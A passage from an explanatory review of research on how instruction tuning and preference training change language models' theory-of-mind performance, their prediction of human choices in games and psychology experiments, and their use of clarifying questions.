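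This result does not show that instruction tuning has no effect. Many of the models were so small that they performed close to chance with or without tuning, which could hide a benefit to the larger ones. The sentence-completion format may also have put tuned models at a disadvantage, since they have learned to answer questions. When Trott and colleagues asked the 21 tuned models a question instead, their average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models did not improve.

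Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same passages to 17 open models and did find a benefit. They were testing an idea from van Duijn's earlier work, that assistant training rewards coordinating with another person's point of view. Instruction-tuned models had about 1.4 times the base models' odds of answering correctly, enough to raise a score of 60% to about 68%. For reasoning models the odds roughly doubled, though this estimate is much less certain.

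Instruction tuning helped most on passages where David had missed the move and that ended with him going to get the wine. Reasoning models did especially badly on those passages, and also lost accuracy when David had seen the move. The test may be unfair to reasoning models, because it used only the probability of the next word and gave them no chance to reason first.

### The effect of "thinks"

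Much of the unevenness comes from one verb. The table gives the accuracy of four OLMo 2 base models at the end of the main stage of text prediction, before post-training.

| What David saw, and how the passage ends | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the move, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| Missed the move, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| Saw the move, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
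| Saw the move, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |

The two larger models do very well on false beliefs, as the first row shows. But even when David has watched the wine go into the fridge, they usually predict that he "thinks" it is in the garage. They seem to have learned that sentences about what someone thinks are often about someone who is wrong.

This makes sense in ordinary language. A speaker who is sure that Bo went to the store will normally say that Alex *knows* it, so "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" hints that Bo may not have gone. In Trott and colleagues' data, people also chose the original location more often after "thinks", and the size of this effect was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. The effect of what David had seen was much larger in people than in any of the 41 models. Reading text may therefore be enough to learn what "thinks" suggests,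 but tracking what David knows as well as people do seems to require something more.

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) changed the last sentence to ask about Marta, who moved the wine herself and always knows where it is. After "Marta thinks", the base version of OLMo 2 13B still wrongly favoured the place she had moved it from, even though it could report where the wine was at the end of the story and that Marta had moved it there.

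Kouwenhoven and colleagues also measured how the internal activity of OLMo 2 7B Instruct differed between passages ending in "thinks" and matching passages ending in an action, then added this difference to the model's activity on the action passages. The model became more accurate when the character had missed the move and less accurate when the character had seen it, just as if the passage had ended in "thinks".

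A higher score on false-belief stories after post-training could therefore just mean that the model assumes more often that characters are mistaken.

### Predicting how people bargain

A story about wine has a known right answer, but real people are harder to predict because they may be stubborn, suspicious or out for revenge. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of repeated game.

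- **Bargaining.** Two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. The person accepts or rejects each offer, and if they never agree, both get nothing.
- **Persuasion.** A seller describes a product whose quality varies, and the person decides whether to buy. The seller profits from every sale, so the person has to judge over 20 rounds how far to trust the descriptions.
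- **Negotiation.** A buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and either can walk away and deal with someone else.
- **Matrix games.** Both players choose between two options at once, and a table of payoffs sets what each earns. One of the two games was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can cooperate with the other or betray them. People played ten rounds.

For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and history of the game, then recorded the probability it gave to each possible choice. They calculated the correlation between these probabilities and people's actual choices, and counted how often each version of a model had the higher correlation. They repeated the comparison on matrix games played only once and on choices between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 and an 80% chance of $7.

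| Decisions | Base model predicted better | Trained version predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the repeated games, the base model predicted better in 213 comparisons and the trained version in 22. In the one-shot games and lotteries, the trained version usually did better.

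The same reversal appeared within the repeated games. In the first round of bargaining, before the players had any history, the trained version predicted better in 61 pairs and the base model in 32. From the second round on, the base model predicted better in 82 pairs and the trained version in 4. General damage from post-training is an unlikely explanation, since it should have made the trained versions worse at everything.

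Prompt format does not explain the result either. Base models kept a lead of about five to one whether both versions received plain text or the chat format that only the trained version had learned. A trained model might still treat the prompt as a request to play well and answer with its own best move. To test this, the researchers told the models to predict what a participant had decided. They ran this test in bargaining and negotiation, and the base models led by 105 to 3.

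The difference looks larger in the counts than in the underlying predictions. The researchers left out pairs in which either version often favoured words that weren't valid choices, or in which neither version reached a correlation of 0.3. With every pair included, the base models' lead fell from about 10:1 to about 4:1. Hardly any model reached a correlation of 0.5, so even the better predictors missed much of what people did. The gap also varied by game. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the median difference in correlation was 0.36 in bargaining but only 0.11 in the repeated matrix games.

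### What people do and what they endorse

Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern with a distinction from the social sciences between normative theories, which describe how people *should* act, and descriptive theories, which describe how they *do* act. On their reading, post-training pushes a model towards the choices people endorse. This helps when people follow the norms, which is more likely in a simple, one-off decision, but hurts when they bluff, retaliate or hold a grudge, which requires a history of interaction.

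They tested part of this explanation on the one-shot matrix games by calculating each game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. People's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62. The trained models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average and the base models' at 0.28. The trained version was closer to the equilibrium in 59 of 76 pairs.

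However, the researchers use "normative" for both the choice that game theory recommends and the cooperative or fair choice that raters would approve of, and these can conflict. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is mutual betrayal. Raters might well prefer an assistant that suggests cooperation. In the equilibrium test, trained models moved towards game theory, but the proposed cause, training on approval, would more naturally move them towards fairness. Shapira and colleagues also point out that textbooks discuss one-shot games at length, and training may have reinforced textbook answers. That could happen during instruction tuning, without any judge preferring one reply to another.

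One account of the mechanism uses the formula for the ideal result of preference training, which multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a base model has learned that 40% of people reject a stingy offer. If accepting scores one point more than rejecting and λ is 0.5, training will cut the predicted rejection rate from 40% to about 8%. Training can therefore nearly eliminate a rare or disapproved choice from the model's predictions even though people still make it.

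A general lean towards agreement could make a model badly wrong about how *often* people reject offers, but a correlation depends mostly on whether the model gives higher probabilities to the offers that people accept. If training made acceptance more likely by the same factor everywhere, the order of the offers would stay the same and the correlation would normally stay positive. In bargaining, however, Llama 3.1 70B's correlation fell from 0.39 before post-training to −0.27 afterwards, so the trained model tended to give higher probabilities of acceptance to offers that people refused. A general lean towards agreement can't explain this reversal. Post-training must have changed which offers the model rated as more likely to be accepted.

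An error of this kind could make an assistant's advice less useful. Suppose the daughter mentions that her father now has to take a pill twice a day. An assistant that expects people to do as they should may assume he will take every dose, and so not explain what to do if he misses one. Nobody has shown that the bargaining results carry over to such advice, but they are a reason to test whether they do.

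### Nearly 26 million responses

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared models on a much wider range of behaviour. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions and everything the person did. In one experiment, people pressed one key if a string of letters was an English word, such as "seaplane", and another if it was not, such as "bunkpunk".

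The researchers measured how much probability a model gave to each response a person actually made. They scored this probability with the same logarithmic penalty that developers use to train preference models. A lower penalty means a better prediction.

Post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families had higher penalties than their base models in almost every direct comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models with additional training on images. A difference of 0.11 means the two versions' penalties overlap almost completely, so it would be very hard to tell from a handful of responses which version made the predictions.

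Training a model to process images has little to do with winning approval, but performance also fell after it. Some of the loss may therefore come from any further training that moves a model away from predicting text.

Binz and colleagues considered whether the post-trained models were only overconfident. A forecaster who gives a 99% chance of rain on days when it rains 70% of the time will score very poorly, but is still right to expect rain. If overconfidence were the only problem, the models' top predictions should have matched people's choices as often as before post-training. They matched less often, so post-training had also changed which choices the models predicted.

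The gap between base models and instruction-tuned versions grew over four generations of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting human behaviour over the same period, but lost more of that advantage in post-training. Developers changed many things between generations, including the data and the amount of training, so it is unclear from this trend which change widened the gap.

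The losses were largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that people reason with rules of thumb, which a base model learns from text and then loses when it is trained to give correct answers. A model that has learned to answer trick questions correctly has trouble predicting the answers of participants who fall for them.

### Whether personal details help

If a model can take a particular person's perspective, knowing more about that person should help it predict what they will do. Binz and colleagues tested this by putting a short interview before each transcript. The interview gave the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire answers, where the original researchers had recorded them.

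The details made almost no difference. Their effect ranged from a loss of 0.02 standard deviations to a gain of 0.02, and was no better for base models than for instruction-tuned ones. It was negligible even in developmental experiments, where people of different ages are known to behave differently.

This contrasts with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that a short profile of the user made assistants agree with mistaken claims more often. A profile can evidently change what a model does without giving it a more accurate idea of the person. But the interview may also have added little useful information. By the middle of a session, the transcript already contains dozens of the person's own choices, which are probably a better guide to the next one than knowing that the person is 35. A fairer test of perspective-taking would use details that bear directly on the decision, such as what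 the person had misread in the instructions.

### Training on what people chose

Further training can also make a model better at predicting people. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that Binz and others trained on Psych-101, an earlier collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the behaviour of new participants better than existing cognitive models, which psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

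In the 2026 study, Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. It predicted responses better by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10. This gain is more than twice the average loss from instruction tuning. Further training after text prediction therefore does not have to make a model worse at predicting how people behave. The effect depends on the training target. Centaur was trained to predict what people did, whereas an assistant is trained to give answers that somebody judged to be good.

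Critics doubt that we can learn much about minds from Centaur's success. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describes Centaur as a step towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* raises the possibility that Centaur exploits statistical cues in the data without understanding the tasks. The paper tests this by removing the instructions, removing all the context, or replacing the instructions with misleading ones. A person could not do the original task under these conditions. If a model still predicted the original participants' choices well, it would have to be relying on something other than an understanding of what they were trying to do.

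### Predicting a choice without taking a perspective

The same doubt applies to base models. A transcript of a repeated game shows what the person did in earlier rounds, and base models have learned to continue patterns in text. If someone has rejected four low offers in a row, a model can predict a fifth rejection without inferring that the person feels insulted. Llama 2's base version did something similar with the constant "rock" in Riemer and colleagues' games. Pattern continuation would explain the base models' advantage from the second round on just as well as a better grasp of reciprocity and revenge would. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the advantage comes from modelling the opponent or from making better use of the history.

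Many of the experiments in Psych-201 also have little to do with other minds. For example, participants decide whether "bunkpunk" is a word, or which of two slot machines pays better. A model that predicts these responses badly is a poor substitute for human participants in research, but it may still correctly infer what a user believes about her father's heart.

A trained model's errors can also be reasonable behavior for an assistant. The transcripts in Psych-201 address the participant as "you", so the model responds in the participant's place. An assistant that gives the correct answer where people often make a mistake is doing what its developers trained it to do, and it may be able to predict the mistake if asked. The bargaining experiment tested this by explicitly asking for a prediction, and the gap between the models before and after post-training remained, but Psych-201's main comparison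 included no such request.

None of the three comparisons let the models write anything before answering. The researchers used the probabilities that models assigned to the next few words, which makes the comparison fair because both versions of a model can provide them. But this method excludes the written reasoning that helped assistants so much in Ackerman's game, so a post-trained model that did worse than its base version might do better if it could reason in writing first.

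The three studies are also limited to open models, nearly all with at most 72 billion parameters, because outsiders can compare versions only where developers release both. This excludes the strongest commercial assistants, whose base models are not public. The gap in bargaining grew with model size and the gap on Psych-201 grew with each generation of Qwen, which gives some reason to expect a gap in the leading models too. But the developers of those models use different methods, and some now train explicitly for good judgement about users, so the trend could stop or reverse.

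### Separating the stages of post-training

Even a perfect comparison between a base model and an assistant can't isolate the effect of *preference* training, because the assistant has usually had other kinds of training too. Models labelled "instruct" also differ in how they were trained. Among those that Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested, Llama 3's instruct versions had instruction tuning and DPO, while K2-V2's had only instruction tuning. OLMo 2 and 3 had both, followed by reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check. An average over such models mixes the effects of these training methods.

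The stages could even have opposite effects. Suppose instruction tuning raises a model's score on belief questions by ten points, because the model learns to answer what was asked, and preference training then lowers it by four. Comparing the model before and after post-training would show only the combined gain of six points.

An apparent gain in ability may also reflect a change in how the model responds to the prompt. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models second-order belief problems. In one example, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model has to complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". The base version of Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly 9% of the time, because it nearly always gave the cup's real colour. The instruction-tuned version scored 94%, but the base model could also reach a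 near-perfect score when the prompt set out the steps explicitly.

Steele and colleagues' experiments inside the network support the view that the basic ability is present before preference training. With a few worked examples in the prompt, base models could give both the colour Anna believed the cup to be and its real colour. The researchers found one part of the network's activity that held the colour and another that determined whether the model answered with the believed colour or the real one. When they removed the part that selected the believed colour from the base version of OLMo 2 7B, its accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96% to 0%. Removing random activity of the same size made almost no difference. A base model therefore already has machinery for keeping a stated belief separate from the facts, at least in sentences this simple.

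To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers would need to save a model after instruction tuning and make two copies. One copy would get preference training and the other an equal amount of different training. They would then give the saved model and both copies a test that all three could handle, and repeat the procedure to check that the result was not a fluke of one training run.

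OLMo 2 allows part of this comparison because its developers released the model after each training stage. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that instruction tuning and DPO somewhat improved the smaller models' answers about characters who had missed the move, and helped the largest model least. For characters who had *seen* the move, post-training mostly made no difference, but the 32-billion-parameter model became clearly worse. Rivière and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter model improved markedly after post-training when the character had missed the move and the passage ended with an action, but the bias after "thinks" remained.

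Both studies attribute the improvement to instruction tuning and DPO together, so it is still unclear how much preference training contributed. Researchers have separated the two in an experiment on a different behaviour, how often a model checks that it has understood the user. Neither study compared its models with copies that had a different kind of training. The largest model's decline suggests that it may have learned to expect characters to be mistaken, as OpenAI's o3-mini seemed to when it reasoned for longer.

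## Whether assistants find out what their users mean

An assistant that can't tell how much the daughter knows about atrial fibrillation can ask her. The couples Eyal and colleagues studied understood each other far better by asking than by imagining the other's perspective.

### Common ground

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the people in a conversation share. They build and check it with conversational moves called grounding acts. Suppose the daughter phones a health line and tells a nurse that her father has just found out he has atrial fibrillation. The nurse could respond in three ways:

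- **Acknowledgement.** "I see." The nurse signals that she has understood and that the daughter can go on.
- **Clarifying question.** "Do you mean a doctor told him today?" The nurse checks what "just" meant before relying on it.
- **Follow-up question.** "How is he feeling about it?" The nurse takes the message as understood and asks for more.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) mention in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* that putting "OK" in front of a question is a simple way to distinguish the two kinds. "OK, how is he feeling about it?" sounds natural, but "OK, do you mean a doctor told him today?" sounds odd because people say "OK" once they have understood.

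Someone can ask questions out of habit, without noticing a gap in what they know, so researchers need to look at when a model asks as well as how often.

### Replaying human conversations

Shaikh and colleagues took 100 conversations each of three kinds: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave a model the conversation so far, had it write the next message in that role, and compared the result with what the person had written. GPT-4 sorted the messages into grounding acts, and its labels mostly matched the researchers' own.

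The main model was GPT-3.5, now long obsolete. The researchers calculated that its messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. In one conversation, someone leaving for a new job wrote that their friends, who were also colleagues, were upset about it. The human supporter said that this could be awkward and asked whether the person was happy about the new job. GPT-3.5 expressed sympathy and went straight to advice.

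The gap varied widely by setting. In emotional support, people asked follow-up questions in 27.9% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 10.8%, while in the English lessons the rates were 12.0% and 11.6%. Some of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. A message counted as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else, so "I understand" followed by three sentences of advice did not qualify.

The researchers also read 160 messages in which a person had used a grounding act and the model had not. The model had left out an empathetic acknowledgement in 44% of them, a follow-up question in 39%, and a question to check the speaker's meaning in only 17%. The 77.5% therefore mostly reflects missing empathy and follow-up questions, and much less failures to check meaning.

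To compare timing, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far two parties agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In emotional support conversations, GPT-3.5 and people agreed on whether to ask a follow-up question in about 71% of turns, which corresponds to a score of 0.12. Given how often each asked, they would have agreed in about 67% by chance. Two human counsellors who independently wrote the next message from the same text scored 0.36. People evidently differ over when to ask, but they agreed with each other much more than GPT-3.5 agreed with them.

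### What preference training changed

To separate the effects of the training stages, Shaikh and colleagues instruction-tuned an open base model, Mistral 7B, saving ten copies along the way. They chose the copy whose timing best matched people's, trained it further with DPO, and saved another ten. They tested every copy on the emotional-support conversations.

Instruction tuning had no detectable effect on timing. During DPO, agreement with people's timing fell fairly steadily as training went on, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements. These correlations don't measure the size of the decline. Agreement (κ) for follow-up questions was 0.18 in the model with only instruction tuning and 0.15 in the one with DPO. For acknowledgements, it was 0.27 and 0.19. Both differences are smaller than the margins of error on the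 individual scores.

DPO made some grounding acts rarer, but it made acknowledgements, which signal understanding, more common. They rose from 12.1% of messages to 19.1%, compared with 12.9% for people. However, their timing matched people's less closely than before.

An AI judge supplied the preferences for this experiment, so its biases could have caused the decline. The researchers therefore also tested versions of Llama 7B that others had trained on human feedback, including Bai and colleagues' comparisons. The table gives the share of messages containing each act, with κ in brackets.

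| | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% (0.36) | 12.9% (0.30) | 3.1% (0.48) |
| Base model | 15.6% (0.18) | 15.3% (0.23) | 3.0% (0.14) |
| With instruction tuning | 15.2% (0.19) | 16.7% (0.29) | 2.2% (0.14) |
| With instruction tuning and DPO | 11.2% (0.12) | 16.1% (0.18) | 2.1% (0.05) |
| With instruction tuning and RLHF | 12.1% (0.13) | 14.1% (0.20) | 2.6% (0.07) |

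Timing got worse for all three acts with both DPO and RLHF. The rates changed less consistently; clarifying questions, for example, became slightly more common after RLHF. The base model asked clarifying questions about as often as people did, but mostly at different points, so judging it by frequency alone would greatly overstate its skill.

These comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of preference training than the before-and-after tests on false-belief stories and bargaining games do. But they cover only two small, old models and one kind of conversation. They also don't include a copy of either model that was given some other training instead, so further training of any kind could explain part of the decline.

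### Why the questions lost

Shaikh and colleagues found a likely cause in the AI judge's preferences. Only 13.77% of the preferred answers contained a question of any kind, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones.

This bias is mild. If questions were spread independently across the pairs, an answer with a question would beat one without about 42% of the time. But preference training can magnify such a bias, as it can a bias towards agreement. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 42% win rate means answers with questions score about 0.34 lower. In the idealised solution, a model that asked questions in 20% of its answers before training would ask them in 11% with λ at 0.5, and in fewer than 1% with λ at 0.1. Mistral's rate of follow-up questions actually fell much less, from 20.0% to 16.0%.

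The researchers suggest that judges who see a single exchange favour responses that are immediately relevant to the prompt, while a question helps only a turn later. But nobody tested whether this judge penalised the questions themselves or something that often came with them, such as a less detailed answer.

A prompt could make GPT-3.5 ask more questions, but the model still differed from people in how often and when it asked them. The prompt instructed it to use grounding acts carefully, like a trained therapist, and not to overuse them. Follow-up questions rose from 10.8% of its messages to 42.3%, about one and a half times the rate for people. Their timing matched people's more closely than before, with κ rising from 0.12 to 0.26. Clarifying questions rose from zero to 1.2%, but their timing matched people's slightly less well than expected by chance.

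### Who does the clarifying

People playing a role may not talk as they would to a real assistant, so *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied logs of real conversations with OpenAI models. The logs came from WildChat, a public collection, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, the paper used conversations in which a person played the assistant.

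| | Model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for clarification | 6% of turns | 3% |
| Assistant asks for clarification | 2% | 2% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User's follow-ups for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |

The models asked for clarification about as often as the people playing assistants, but the amount users had to clear up differed. The comparison is rough because the conversations covered different tasks.

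An assistant can give more than the user asked for instead of asking a question. For example, if it isn't sure whether someone wants a story or a plan for one, it can write both. The user gets what they wanted without another turn, but has to read more to find it.

Early misunderstandings tended to be followed by more. In WildChat, 12% of users' first reactions corrected or restated something, and after one such message the chance that the next would do the same was 30%. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. Users also gave up and started again. In 10.7% of WildChat sessions, they repeated or corrected a request from the previous half hour. This pattern could come from uncorrected misunderstandings or from difficult requests that would have needed several corrections whatever the assistant did, and the logs don't show which.

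The researchers also built a test, Rifts, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. A program trained on the logs predicted whether each user would go on to correct, clarify or extend the conversation. If it predicted any of these, the tested model was supposed to ask a suitable question before answering. Seven models, all now outdated, averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from choosing at random among a clarifying question, a follow-up question and neither.

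The assistants scored so low because they almost never asked questions. They were right on 96% of the messages that needed no clarifying question, but on only 2% of those that did. The standard for which messages need clarification is also debatable. "What causes tailbone pain?" counts as needing it, though a list of common causes might satisfy many people who ask. The program's predictions were only modestly better than chance, scoring 0.61 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

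### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

A model may fail to ask what a user means because it doesn't notice the ambiguity, or because it notices and answers anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which had more than one reading. The answer to "Who played Annie?", for instance, depends on which film the person has in mind. GPT-4.1 identified 75.5% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, but it asked for clarification 0.3% of the time when it had to answer them. No model asked for clarification more than about 5% of the time.

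GPT-4.1 also called about half of the clear questions ambiguous, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but about as often on clear questions (5.4%) as on ambiguous ones (4.9%). The researchers had also told the models to answer, which would discourage anyone from asking.

GPT-4.1 did much better in a test that allowed for questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scored models on whether they found out what a user wanted and subtracted points for each extra turn. GPT-4.1 came second to Gemini 3.1 Pro. K2-Think V2, a reasoning model, often worked out what the user wanted but took so many turns that its overall score was strongly negative. GPT-4.1 therefore seems able to ask questions, and its failure to ask in the first test seems to be a default that depends on the setting.

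### Agents that stop to ask

Newer assistants often work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks, and some of them ask questions much more readily. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested three models on office work, running 100 sessions with each. The instructions were incomplete, and the models had a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

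When the models did ask, they asked late, with GPT-5.2's first question coming on average 43% of the way through the work and Claude's 50%. In a separate experiment on a different set of tasks, the researchers supplied the missing information at fixed points. Agents that started with an unclear goal and learned it 10% of the way through solved 78% of tasks in at least one of three attempts, almost as many as agents with full instructions from the start (80%). Agents that learned the goal 30% of the way through solved 50%, and those that learned it 70% of the way through did about as well as those that never learned it (40%). Information about which data to use stayed useful until about halfway, perhaps because an agent can find some of it by exploring.

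An agent's harness, the software that supplies its model with context and tools, also affects whether it asks. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses and found that how often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models. A difference in how often two products ask is therefore weak evidence about how their developers trained the models.

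In the same study, asking helped least when the instructions left out or blurred a restriction. Agents completed nearly as many tasks as before (2.1 percentage points fewer), but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell by 73 points. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions the agents did ask would have prevented few of these violations. Part of this is unavoidable, since an agent has no reason to ask about a rule it doesn't suspect exists. A colleague might suspect the rule, though, because they know what the person giving the instructions usually cares about.

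Data from everyday use is more favourable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, its coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so post-training can evidently encourage questions as well as discourage them. Anthropic cautions that Claude may still ask needlessly or at the wrong moments, which the 2023 study's measure of timing would detect.

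Models also differ in how well they choose their questions. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a user asks for code to "organize" a list. A GPT-5 coding model asks whether this means sorting it. Qwen2.5-Coder, an older model, asks about other details and gets to the sorting order only on its third turn.

### Using the answer

Asking users a question helps only if the assistant uses the reply. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) had people and an AI work together on a task, sometimes without a shared view of it. The AI often failed to clarify what it meant even when its partner asked, and often kept its assumptions after being corrected. Both sides did less checking when they lacked a shared view, though they should have needed more.

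An assistant may also say that it accepts a correction and then carry on as before. If a user tells an assistant that her father is 80 and has weak kidneys, a reply of "Thanks, that's helpful" doesn't show that the advice has changed. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) found this problem most clearly in coding, where later work builds on early assumptions. The overall gap between acknowledging corrections and acting on them was modest. Gemini 2.5 Pro acknowledged corrections slightly more often than it acted on them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did the reverse.

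### When people want an answer

Many users would rather have an answer than a question, and a judge who prefers direct answers may be representing them correctly. A simple rule shows when they are right. Asking is worthwhile if

chance of guessing wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Suppose an assistant's best guess at what someone means is wrong 20% of the time, and answering a clarifying question takes the person 30 seconds. If a wrong guess takes a minute to fix, guessing loses 12 seconds on average, so the assistant should just answer. But if a wrong guess leads an agent to spend an hour building the wrong report, guessing loses 12 minutes on average, so it should ask. A low rate of questions could therefore be reasonable in casual chat, but Gemini 3 Flash asking no questions during long office tasks is harder to defend.

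The rule depends on people noticing when the assistant guesses wrong. The daughter who thinks atrial fibrillation is a heart attack may not realise that an answer written for a nurse hasn't corrected her mistake. An assistant can also explain the condition in plain words and then ask whether she has to make a decision soon.

Recent evidence suggests that people don't mind relevant questions. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or a flat. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. These people rated its understanding of what mattered to them higher (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9) and were more satisfied. Only 17% found that answering took extra effort. The questions also reduced requests for changes on grounds of personal preference, to 11% of cases compared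 with 19% in the other group.

However, the researchers had selected the questions for relevance and offered two answers to choose from for each, and the participants were paid for their time. People in a hurry might be less patient, especially with the poorly chosen questions that models sometimes ask.

The questions also made people less careful. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke one of the stated requirements. People who had answered questions spent less time reading these faulty recommendations and accepted 52% of them unchanged, compared with 39% among the others. They were most easily misled on the topics they had discussed, accepting 60% of recommendations with a fault in a part the assistant had asked about and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install a smart lock themselves and respect that choice,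 but recommend a lock that would arrive a week after the deadline.

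## Whether perspective-taking can be trained directly

A model can win a judge's approval without understanding the user, so researchers have tried rewarding perspective-taking more directly. They reward models for answering theory-of-mind questions correctly, for bringing a conversation to a good outcome, or for imitating a person convincingly.

### Reward for correct answers

A false-belief question has a known answer, so a program can grade a model's answers. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five small Qwen2.5 models with this kind of grading on 3,200 questions. Most came from Hi-ToM, a set of computer-written stories in which people move an object between containers and leave the room at different times. The rest came from ExploreToM, which Sclar and colleagues produced with a story-writing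 program.

The model had to write its reasoning and then an answer. A correct answer in the right format scored 3 points, a wrong answer in the right format −1, and anything in the wrong format −3. The model tried each question 16 times, and training made the attempts that scored above the average for that question more likely. If 4 attempts were right and 12 wrong, all in the right format, the average would be 0, so each right attempt would be 3 points above it and each wrong one 1 point below. If all 16 were right, they would all score the same as the average, and the model would learn nothing from that question.

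For comparison, Lu and colleagues trained copies of the same models to imitate the correct answers, with no reward and no reasoning. The table shows scores on Hi-ToM, whose questions range from plain facts to fourth-order beliefs.

| Model size | Before training | Reward | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 30.3% | 70.8% | 81.0% |
| 1.5B | 40.7% | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| 3B | 39.2% | 81.2% | 87.0% |
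| 7B | 52.2% | 83.3% | 87.3% |
| 7B, version for long texts | 40.7% | 84.5% | 86.5% |

GPT-4o scored 69%, so tiny models trained with either method outscored a much larger one. Imitation did slightly better than reward at every model size. If a model can reach 87% by copying answers, without practising how to work out what each person believes from what they saw, the test may not require that reasoning.

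The smaller models seem to have dropped the reasoning steps even when they had room to write them. The 1.5B model's responses became 88% shorter while its score nearly doubled, and the two smallest models often just repeated the answer. The 7B models kept writing at length, and their reasoning was useful. When GPT-4o-mini read the long-text model's reasoning about fourth-order questions, with the conclusion removed, its accuracy rose from 31% to 77%. Training with reward left the models' scores on school mathematics unchanged, while training by imitation cut them to almost zero.

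*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) tested whether such gains carry over to other tests. A 7B Qwen2.5 model was trained on seven combinations of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM, the last of which is a set of conversations that characters join and leave. Scores rose steeply on the datasets used in training, from 27% to 92% on FANToM. On OpenToM, a set of stories kept out of training, the model scored 59% before training and between 57% and 62% after. A model that had learned to answer FANToM's two-option questions also did no better than before on questions that asked it to list which characters knew something.

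Before training, the model's accuracy on Hi-ToM, a test of nested beliefs, fell from 66% on first-order questions to 34% on fourth-order ones. After training on the first three orders, it rose from 73% on first-order questions to 94% on fourth-order ones, which the model had never practised. Anyone working through each person's beliefs in turn should find four layers harder than one. Sarangi and Salam concluded that the model had learned a pattern in how the stories are put together.

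### An audit of the training data

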